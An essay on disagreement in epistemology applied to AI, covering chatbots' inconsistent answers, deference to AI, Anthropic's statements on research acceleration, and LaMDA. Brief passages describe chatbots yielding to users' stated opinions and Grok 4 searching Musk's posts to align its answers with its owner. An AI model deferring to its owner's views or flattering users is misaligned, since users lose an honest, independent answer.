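Relativists say that Abe accepts and Ben rejects the same proposition, which is true relative to Abe's taste and false relative to Ben's. In *Faultless Disagreement*, Kölbel asks whether people can really disagree in this way without either being at fault. Dugas argues that they can't. If Abe and Ben really disagree, their beliefs contradict each other and can't both be true, but relativism allows both to be true.

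MacFarlane answers that accuracy also depends on who is assessing the claim. Ben's claim is inaccurate by Abe's taste, Abe's is inaccurate by Ben's, and the two are not both accurate by any single taste. On his view, a man who loved fish fingers at ten and now finds them horrible should take back what he used to say about them, whereas on a contextualist account his earlier claim was accurate and can stand.

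Cappelen and Hawthorne defend a form of contextualism with a different example. Jim wakes with a terrible toothache and says, "Today won't be fun." His friend, who is having a birthday party, says, "Today will be fun." Nobody who knows the circumstances thinks they disagree. Cappelen and Hawthorne expect the impression of disagreement to fade in other cases too, once people reflect on how much tastes depend on culture and physiology.

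A chatbot has never tasted liquorice, so it can hardly be reporting its own reactions when it calls liquorice delicious in one conversation and disgusting in another. The natural reading is that it is describing how liquorice tastes to people. Many people love it and many hate it, so both answers may be partly right. Opposite answers about taste are therefore poor evidence of a disagreement, whichever theory of taste is correct.

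### When one side has no settled view

Suppose Anna asks a chatbot whether hot water can freeze faster than cold, and it answers "No". If it has a stable belief that hot water can't freeze faster, she disagrees with it just as she disagrees with Ben. But it might give each answer half the time, with nothing else it does depending on the matter. *Interworld Disagreement* (Moruzzi and Volpe, 2019) distinguishes disagreeing with a proposition from disagreeing with somebody's attitude or speech act. The paper applies this distinction to people in different possible worlds, but it helps here too. Anna can still reject the proposition that hot water can't freeze faster, as she could if a child had spelled it out by accident with fridge magnets, but the chatbot has no opposing belief for her to disagree with.

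Many writers use "disagreement" for this looser relation. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) apply the word whenever a system's output differs from the course of action a doctor prefers. They add that they don't mean to imply the system is a full-fledged agent.

If the chatbot samples its answer from fixed probabilities of 70% for "Yes" and 30% for "No", getting both answers need not mean that two parties disagree, because a single believer with one credence could have produced both. The case for a disagreement is stronger if each instance reached its answer through long reasoning, then defended it and relied on it when giving advice.

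The chatbot might also have a steady credence of 0.5, which is different from having no view. In an example from *Disagreement, Credences, and Outright Belief*, Marc has a credence of 0.6 that it is raining in Barcelona, and Lucy has a credence of 0.9. Cappelen and Hawthorne think the word "disagreement" fits beliefs better than credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) applies the word to any difference in confidence, but concedes that this is slightly artificial. MacFarlane's condition doesn't fit Marc and Lucy well, since a credence of 0.6 is neither true nor false. But Lucy can still ask whether Marc's lower credence is a reason to reduce her own.

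### What to do about a peer who disagrees

Philosophers have mostly studied disagreement between epistemic peers, people who are equally well placed to judge a question. David Christensen imagines two friends who divide a restaurant bill in their heads. One calculates that each person owes $43, and the other calculates $45. They have always been equally reliable at such sums, and neither is more tired or has drunk more. Christensen thinks each should become much less confident in her own figure, and about equally confident in the other's. Adam Elga defended the equal-weight view, the general principle that people should give a peer's opinion the same weight as their own.

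Giving two answers equal weight can mean having a credence below one half in each. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Danny and Janice know that when their answers to homework problems differed, each was right 40% of the time and both were wrong the other 20%. If they differ on a new problem and neither has an advantage, Danny should be 40% confident in his own answer. More generally, *Conciliation and Peer-Demotion in the Epistemology of Disagreement (2012)* describes the conciliatory approach as moving towards a peer's opinion in proportion to one's trust in that peer.

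The best-known opponent of equal weight is Kelly, who argued in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2006) that the right response depends on who has assessed the evidence correctly. If Danny's answer follows from the figures, they still support it even though Janice made a mistake. But Danny may be unable to tell which of them made the mistake, since a wrong sum can feel exactly like a right one. Kelly later took a middle position, on which the original evidence and the peer's opinion both count.

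Conciliation also implies that its own defenders should be less confident of it, because capable philosophers reject it. In *More Hope for Conciliationism*, Justin argues that the view can survive, while noting that one critic has already written its "obituary".

Part of this dispute depends on whether one body of evidence permits only one view. The uniqueness thesis says that, given the same evidence, at most one of belief, disbelief and suspended judgement is reasonable. If so, two people who share all their evidence and still disagree can't both be reasonable. Permissivists think both people sometimes can be, for instance because they differ in how much they care about William James's two goals of gaining truths and avoiding errors. That difference might allow one juror with a credence of 0.7 in the defendant's guilt to believe him guilty while another suspends judgement. It is harder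 to see how it could allow a third to believe him innocent.

Roger White objected that if the evidence permitted both belief and disbelief, a person might as well take a pill that produced one of them at random. A model that answers the question about water immediately, by a random draw, resembles White's pill-taker. Monday's and Tuesday's instances had the same weights and question, so they had the same evidence. If their answers expressed beliefs and the uniqueness thesis is true, at least one belief was unreasonable. Even a permissivist would struggle to defend both, because the instances had the same standards and goals.

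### Whether a model can be a peer

The Stanford Encyclopedia lists factors that affect how well placed someone is to judge, including ability, evidence, background knowledge, time, distractions, bias and attentiveness. Pozzi and colleagues doubt that one can compare doctors with AI systems this way, because concepts such as intelligence and freedom from bias are hard to apply to the systems. But the Encyclopedia also describes a "likelihood peer", who only has to be about as likely as the other party to answer correctly. A model, like a barometer, can meet that standard even if it has no beliefs.

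Several recent works also set the question of belief aside. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, observes that AI systems can often act much like experts, advisors and peers. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, argue that a system can be a source of authority without being an expert, and that it may fit both the category "scientific instrument" and the category "expert". Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, define artificial epistemic agents by their pursuit of goals like knowledge and their effects on what people know, whether or not they can form justified beliefs.

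The equal-weight view requires two parties to be equally reliable when they disagree, not just overall. A geography teacher may think a chatbot is as reliable as she is about capital cities, but if it told her that the capital of France was Lyon, she would still conclude that it was wrong. In the Encyclopedia's terms, it is her likelihood peer but not her "conditional peer", because she doesn't expect it to be right as often as she is when they differ. This reasoning is sensible about Paris, but she could misuse it to dismiss every objection. A record of past disagreements, like Danny and Janice's, would guard against that.

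Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, considers whether a user should simply adopt the answer of a system that is more reliable than she is. He calls the view that the system's output should replace her own reasons "AI Preemptionism". The main argument for this view is based on the system's track record, since a user who mixes in her own weaker judgement risks making more mistakes. Lange rejects this view partly because users may wrongly assume that the system has already considered everything they know. He thinks the output should count as one reason among others.

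Each position is partly right. Suppose a scan is equally likely to be normal or abnormal, a system reads such scans correctly 90% of the time and a doctor 80%, and their errors are independent. The probability that the system is right and the doctor wrong is 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.18, and the probability of the reverse is 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.08. So when they disagree, the system is right 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08) of the time, or about 69%. If the doctor has to pick one reading, she should pick the system's, as preemptionists say. But her own reading should lower her confidence in it from 90% to 69%, which might be a good reason to order another test.

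Lange's practical rule is to defer to the system by default, but to withhold or reconsider deference when the question is outside the field where the system has proved reliable, there are signs of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has evidence that the system plausibly didn't consider. In ordinary cases, this rule comes close to the preemption he rejects.

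The last exception fits a case that Pozzi and colleagues describe. A 75-year-old with a history of intestinal bleeding has a small clot in the lung. An imaginary AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while an experienced doctor prefers to monitor the patient closely. The system has compared the patient with similar patients, and the doctor has also heard about the patient's bad experiences with these drugs. Their evidence differs, so both can be reasonable even if the uniqueness thesis is true. The doctor can suspend judgement about which option is better, but she still has to choose one.

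### Five answers that agree

Agreement can raise a person's confidence, just as disagreement can lower it. How much it should raise it depends on whether the answers are independent, meaning that, given the truth, one source's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Sources that have never been in contact can still fail this test. For example, five newspapers that print the same agency report will all repeat its errors.

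Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand, and each source is right 80% of the time whichever answer is correct. One "yes" makes the odds 4 to 1 in favour. Each further independent "yes" multiplies the odds by 4, so five make them 1,024 to 1, a probability of over 99.9%. If the other four sources only repeated the first one's judgement, the probability is still 80%.

Even a small chance of a common origin makes a large difference. Suppose there is a 10% chance that all five answers repeat one judgement and a 90% chance that they are independent:

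- Probability of five right answers: 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.375
- Probability of five wrong answers: 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.020

The risk that five agreeing answers are wrong then rises from one in a thousand to about one in twenty.

When one model is asked the same question repeatedly, its answers are separate random draws from the same weights. If those weights give a wrong answer a probability of 99%, five samples will almost always agree on it. More samples give a better estimate of which answer the model is most likely to give, but they add no evidence that this answer is true. In the tests by Cicek and his colleagues, GPT-5 mini judged 13.9% of the hypotheses wrongly ten times out of ten. If its errors were independent and its accuracy were 80%, that would happen about once in ten million hypotheses. When all ten answers agreed, they were right about 84% of the time, which is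 little better than a single answer.

Agreement between samples is more informative when a question has many possible wrong answers. When Gemini 3 Pro answered each SimpleQA question twice, matching answers were right about 87% of the time, compared with about 72% for single answers. A model guessing a birthday will seldom guess the same one twice, so a second sample often reveals the guess. It is much less likely to reveal a mistake the model learned in training.

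Asking five different models removes only some of this dependence. Developers train them on overlapping collections of text, so a misconception common on the internet can reach all of them. Researchers can test for shared errors by looking at multiple-choice questions that two models both get wrong. If each question has four options and the wrong ones are equally tempting, models with independent errors should choose the same wrong option a third of the time. If the rate is much higher, the models' agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is correct, whether the shared errors come from shared training text or from options that would tempt anyone.

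A user can also make the answers less independent by revealing her own opinion. If Anna writes that she is sure hot water freezes faster than cold and asks five chatbots to confirm it, all five may agree because they tend to yield to users. She would do better to ask a neutral question. If two similar models then consistently give different answers, the difference deserves her attention, because their shared training could explain agreement but not a difference.

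## Reconciling conflicting statements by AI systems and their developers

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, wrote that AI was drastically speeding up its own development. Ten days later, Anthropic reported that its measurements did not show AI doubling the pace. A reader might suspect that the company had contradicted itself, or that Amodei disagreed with his staff. Five questions help to find out, and it is best to ask them in this order:

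1. Do the statements express incompatible propositions?
2. Is each of them an assertion?
3. Do both views belong to the same bearer?
4. Does the bearer hold them at the same time?
5. Do they rest on the same evidence?

The chatbot's two answers about hot water don't express conflicting beliefs if they concern different conditions, or if one is a line written for a character. But if both are assertions about the same conditions, at least one is false, and we can use the questions about bearer, time and evidence to identify the kind of mistake.

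| What turns out to be the case | What the conflict is | Whether anyone is in error |
|---|---|---|
| The propositions are compatible | No conflict | Not on this account |
| One statement is not an assertion | A conflict of words only | Not on this account |
| The bearers differ | A disagreement | At least one bearer is wrong |
| One bearer, at different times | A change of view | The bearer was wrong before or is wrong now |
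| One bearer and one time, but different evidence | A failure to combine evidence | At least one belief is false, though each may have had good support |
| Everything is the same | A contradiction | At least one belief is false, and the bearer is incoherent |

The table assumes that the speakers are sincere. A liar can make two conflicting statements without believing both, and she owes her audience a correction even though her beliefs are consistent.

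The question about evidence can matter even for a single bearer. A person has only one body of evidence at any moment, but a company's sales team may not have read its engineers' report, and one conversation with a chatbot may contain a document that another lacks. Evidence also matters between bearers. If Anna and Ben have read about different experiments, both may be reasonable even though one of them is wrong about the water.

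### When a company believes something

Most developers are companies, so the question of who holds a belief requires some account of what a company believes. Attributing to a company whatever most of its employees believe gives odd results. If most of a bank's employees happened to think that Shakespeare didn't write his plays, the bank would still have no view about Shakespeare.

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert holds that a group believes something when its members are jointly committed to believing it as a body. Suppose a reading group settles in discussion that a poem is about grief. If a member later tells the others that it is about the sea, without adding that this is only her own opinion, she can expect a rebuke. The rebuke is justified even if most members privately agree with her, because they have committed to speaking as a group that takes the poem to be about grief.

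Christian List and Philip Pettit, in their book *Group Agency* (2011), put more weight on organisation. On their account, a group can be an agent with beliefs of its own if it has procedures that turn its members' opinions into views it can act on. Designing such procedures is harder than it looks. Suppose three directors will release a new model only if it is reliable (p) and secure against theft (q). They vote on p, on q, and on whether both are true:

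| Director | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Omar | Yes | No | No |
| Lena | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's views are consistent. Omar denies that the model is both reliable and secure because he thinks it is insecure, and Lena denies it because she thinks it is unreliable. Yet by majority vote, the directors affirm that the model is reliable and that it is secure, and deny that it is both, an inconsistency known as the discursive dilemma. The author who expects mistakes in her book could excuse her inconsistency by pointing to how many claims she makes, but the company can't do this because it has made only two.

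The problem extends beyond simple majority voting. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure can do all of the following: accept any consistent opinions the members may have, give the members equal weight, decide every proposition by the same rule using only the votes on that proposition, and always produce a complete and consistent set of views. Requiring unanimity would avoid the contradiction but leave the three directors with no collective view on any of their questions.

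To stay consistent, then, a company can't settle every question by majority vote. The directors could vote only on p and q separately and accept what follows, but then they would release the model although two of them think they shouldn't. They could instead vote only on whether both are true, but then they would hold the model back without a common view of what was wrong with it. Both procedures are consistent, yet they lead to opposite decisions from the same opinions. So to find out what a company believes, one needs to know how it settles such questions and what it then acts on.

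Companies also make statements that leave their commitment unclear. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raises the question of how far a fourfold productivity gain from AI was Anthropic's "institutional view". Anthropic had written only that it took the figure seriously and that the figure fitted its experience of the model. On Gilbert's account, those words commit Anthropic to taking the figure seriously, but hardly to its being correct. On List and Pettit's account, it would matter whether Anthropic planned its hiring and computing budget as if the figure were correct.

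### Anthropic on the speed of progress

Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, appeared on 12 September. Banyan Hill's *This AI Insider Is Sounding the Alarm* quotes it as saying that AI had been "advancing drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Anthropic later wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a document about the model's abilities and risks, that it had not found "a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in its own measurements of how fast it develops models.

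These statements are compatible. Progress at 1.6 times the old rate would be drastically faster but still less than double. Amodei was also describing the whole industry over a few months, whereas the card concerns a sustained change at one company. And the measures could fail to show a doubling even if one had occurred. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the card itself put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

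Later figures show how both statements could be true. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between August and October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. The same calculation at the top of the interval gives about 2.4 times, so it is also possible that AI alone doubled the pace.

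A larger figure for productivity need not conflict with the card either. In informal polls that METR considered very weak evidence, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. Suppose half of a project's time goes to waiting for experiments, and AI makes the other half 12 times as fast. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or about 54%, of the old time, so it moves only about 1.85 times as fast. METR researcher Kwa (2026) inferred from the growth in Anthropic's code that coding agents alone had more than doubled what its researchers get done. Some of his colleagues disagree, but even if he is right, the pace of progress may not have doubled.

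The term "recursive self-improvement" can also make statements seem to conflict when they don't. Amodei wrote that it "is starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic" (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). In the full sense of the term, a model would build its successor without any human involvement. In a second essay, on 30 November, he wrote that AI can't yet do this, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026). That agrees with the card, in which Anthropic judged Opus 5.5 to be far from replacing its research scientists and engineers.

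The other questions would have mattered if Amodei had written that AI had already doubled Anthropic's pace. Both documents contain sincere assertions, so the next question would be whether they have the same bearer. Amodei published the essay on his own website, but Anthropic linked to it in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) and called the model its first release "since we called for pacing the frontier". Anthropic thereby adopted his call as its own. It is less clear that it adopted every factual claim he made in support, just as a party can adopt its leader's policy without vouching for each statistic in the speech.

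Amodei and the team that wrote the card might also have had different evidence. Infobae reports that METR's estimate was higher than the 1.7 times in Anthropic's card for another model, Haiku 5.5, because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. If Amodei had seen such results in September, he could reasonably have had a higher estimate than the team did. The company would then have had to combine what he knew with what its measurement team knew.

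The two documents can still mislead people who read only one of them. Someone who read only the essay might assume AI had at least doubled the pace, while someone who read only the card's summary might think it had made little difference. The card's appeal to outside testing is also weaker than it may appear. Anthropic wrote that external tests were consistent with its conclusion, but METR (2026), which did some of that testing, said it had not set out to verify whether the model met any threshold in the company's policies.

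Outsiders can check the later figures only in part. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the assessment as implying that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that AI was speeding up research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much", and promised an analysis of where the company stood against its policy (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Cotra's reading concerns October, so even if it is correct, the card may have been accurate in September.

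A different complaint is that Anthropic called for slowing down while it was speeding up. "We should slow down" and "we are speeding up" can both be true, just as a smoker can believe he should quit. The complaint is about conduct, so the company can answer it only through its actions. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, which is some evidence that it acts on Amodei's view.

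### Systems that describe their own consciousness

In June 2022, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine published conversations in which the company's language model LaMDA called itself a person and claimed to be aware of its own existence. Google replied that there was no evidence that LaMDA was sentient and plenty of evidence against it.

If LaMDA asserted that it was a person, and Google denied this in the same sense, then one of them was wrong. But it is not clear that LaMDA asserted anything. Lemoine had asked whether it would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient, and a model that had learned to continue a dialogue would probably go along with that premise.

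Developers now try to prevent such claims. In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects three small open models, two from Google's Gemma-2 family and one from Meta's Llama-3 family. Earlier research had found that a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests depends largely on a single direction in its activations. The researchers removed this direction to simulate the models without safety training, then asked them to what extent various things have minds.

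On a scale from 0 to 10, the models' average rating of their own minds rose from 2.17 to 4.77. Their average rating for animals rose from 4.04 to 5.59, closer to the average of 6.25 among 500 people. The models also expressed slightly more belief in God. Their ratings of human minds did not change significantly, and neither did their ability to work out what characters in a story know.

Kim and colleagues then found a direction in the models' activations along which the models agreed more strongly that they were conscious, and pushed the activations that way. The models' rating of their own minds rose to 7.04, but the way the researchers chose the direction almost guaranteed a rise. The side effects are more informative, because the models also moved towards typical human answers on religion, hope and control over one's life. For example, they went from mostly denying life after death to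 mostly affirming it.

These changes are not evidence that the models are conscious, and Kim and colleagues leave that question open. Pushed models attributed almost as much mind to technology (6.82) as to themselves, and in every condition models rated themselves about the same as chatbots in general. If a model could detect whether it was conscious, the two ratings might be expected to differ, although a model that regarded itself as a typical chatbot would still give the same answers. A model with its refusal direction removed also only approximates one without safety training. But when the researchers compared Llama-3 before and after the training that turned it into a chatbot, the direction for claiming consciousness had moved further away from the direction for safe answers.

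It is harder to tell whether the training changed what the models believe or only what they say. Lopez-Sola and colleagues, who cite the experiment in their study of models' worldviews, use "belief" in roughly the interpretationist sense. In that sense, a shift in answers about animals, God and the afterlife together looks like more than a change to one sentence. But all these answers come from surveys, and none shows a model acting on its view.

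An AI system's own answer provides almost no evidence about whether it is conscious. If training makes a system deny consciousness equally often whether or not it is conscious, its denial should not change anyone's credence. The same applies to a system trained to claim consciousness. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic treats the question of Claude's consciousness as open and does not count Claude's reports as evidence, because training shapes them.

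A developer can create a conflict between its own statements and its chatbot's. Suppose a company tells journalists that nobody knows whether its chatbot is conscious, and trains the chatbot to tell users, "I am not conscious." Both statements could be true, since the chatbot might lack consciousness without anyone knowing it. But the company chose the chatbot's answer, so it can't present that answer as the chatbot's independent opinion. It is telling users as fact something it admits it doesn't know. Training the chatbot to answer that nobody knows would remove the problem.

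### Grok and Elon Musk

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and people can question it publicly on his social network, X. In June 2025, a user asked it whether the left or the right had been more violent in the United States since 2016. Grok answered that right-wing violence had been more frequent and more deadly. Musk replied that this was "objectively false", accused Grok of parroting established media, and said he was working on it.

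The two claims are incompatible if they concern the same kind of violence. They might concern different kinds, since a count of killings can favour one answer and a count of damaged buildings the other. If they concern the same kind and Grok had a stable view, Musk and Grok disagreed. Neither contradicted themselves, because Musk's opinion is not Grok's. Musk's opinion is not automatically xAI's either, though an owner who can order changes to the product comes closer to speaking for the company than an ordinary employee.

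A month later, xAI released Grok 4, and users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. The programmer Simon Willison asked it to say in one word whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel". Willison found no instruction to do this in Grok's system prompt, and suspected that the model had inferred that it should from Musk's ownership of xAI. xAI largely confirmed this, explaining that the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could align with the company. xAI changed the system prompt to tell Grok to rely on its own analysis.

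Grok's apparent agreement with Musk means little here. According to xAI, the model started from the premise that it had no opinion, so its answer, "Israel," was closer to a spokesman's statement than to an assertion of its own view. The answer was also based on Musk's posts, so counting Musk and Grok as two sources would count the same opinion twice.

### Making a system agree with its maker

A company can be responsible for what its chatbot writes even if the company hasn't asserted it, and the extent of that responsibility depends on its role in producing the statement. If xAI had instructed Grok to give Musk's opinion on Israel, the answer would have been the company's own message, and xAI would have owed people a defence of it. The company apparently didn't intend the behaviour, so it owed people an explanation and a fix but had no belief of its own to retract. The same is true of Grok's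 answer about political violence. xAI should have corrected that answer if it was wrong; otherwise, Musk should have corrected his own statement.

When an AI system and its developer disagree, the developer can always end the conflict by changing the system, but whether this resolves anything depends on how the developer makes the change. Suppose xAI had found that Grok's answer relied on a study that left out a whole category of attacks. If xAI had supplied better data, Grok might have changed its answer for a reason that would also persuade a neutral historian. That change would be a revision, because better evidence would have ended the disagreement.

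Instructing Grok to say that both sides have been equally violent would also hide its disagreement with its developer, but would give it no reason to believe the claim. Grok might accept the claim as a lawyer accepts her client's innocence, and continue to rely on the opposite elsewhere. Further training could change its beliefs as well. Grok and its developer would then agree, but if the developer was wrong, both would now be mistaken, and users would have lost a source that might have alerted them to the error.

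An outsider can partly tell these cases apart. After the change, she could ask the chatbot to list every fatal political attack since 2016, with the attacker's motive and the death toll, without mentioning Musk or xAI. If the totals still support the old answer, the instruction has only hidden the conflict. If they support the new one, she should check the list against public records, because training could have altered it too. She could also show the chatbot good evidence against the company's position. A system that had changed its view for a reason should be able to change it again, whereas one trained only to agree would probably keep repeating the company's view.
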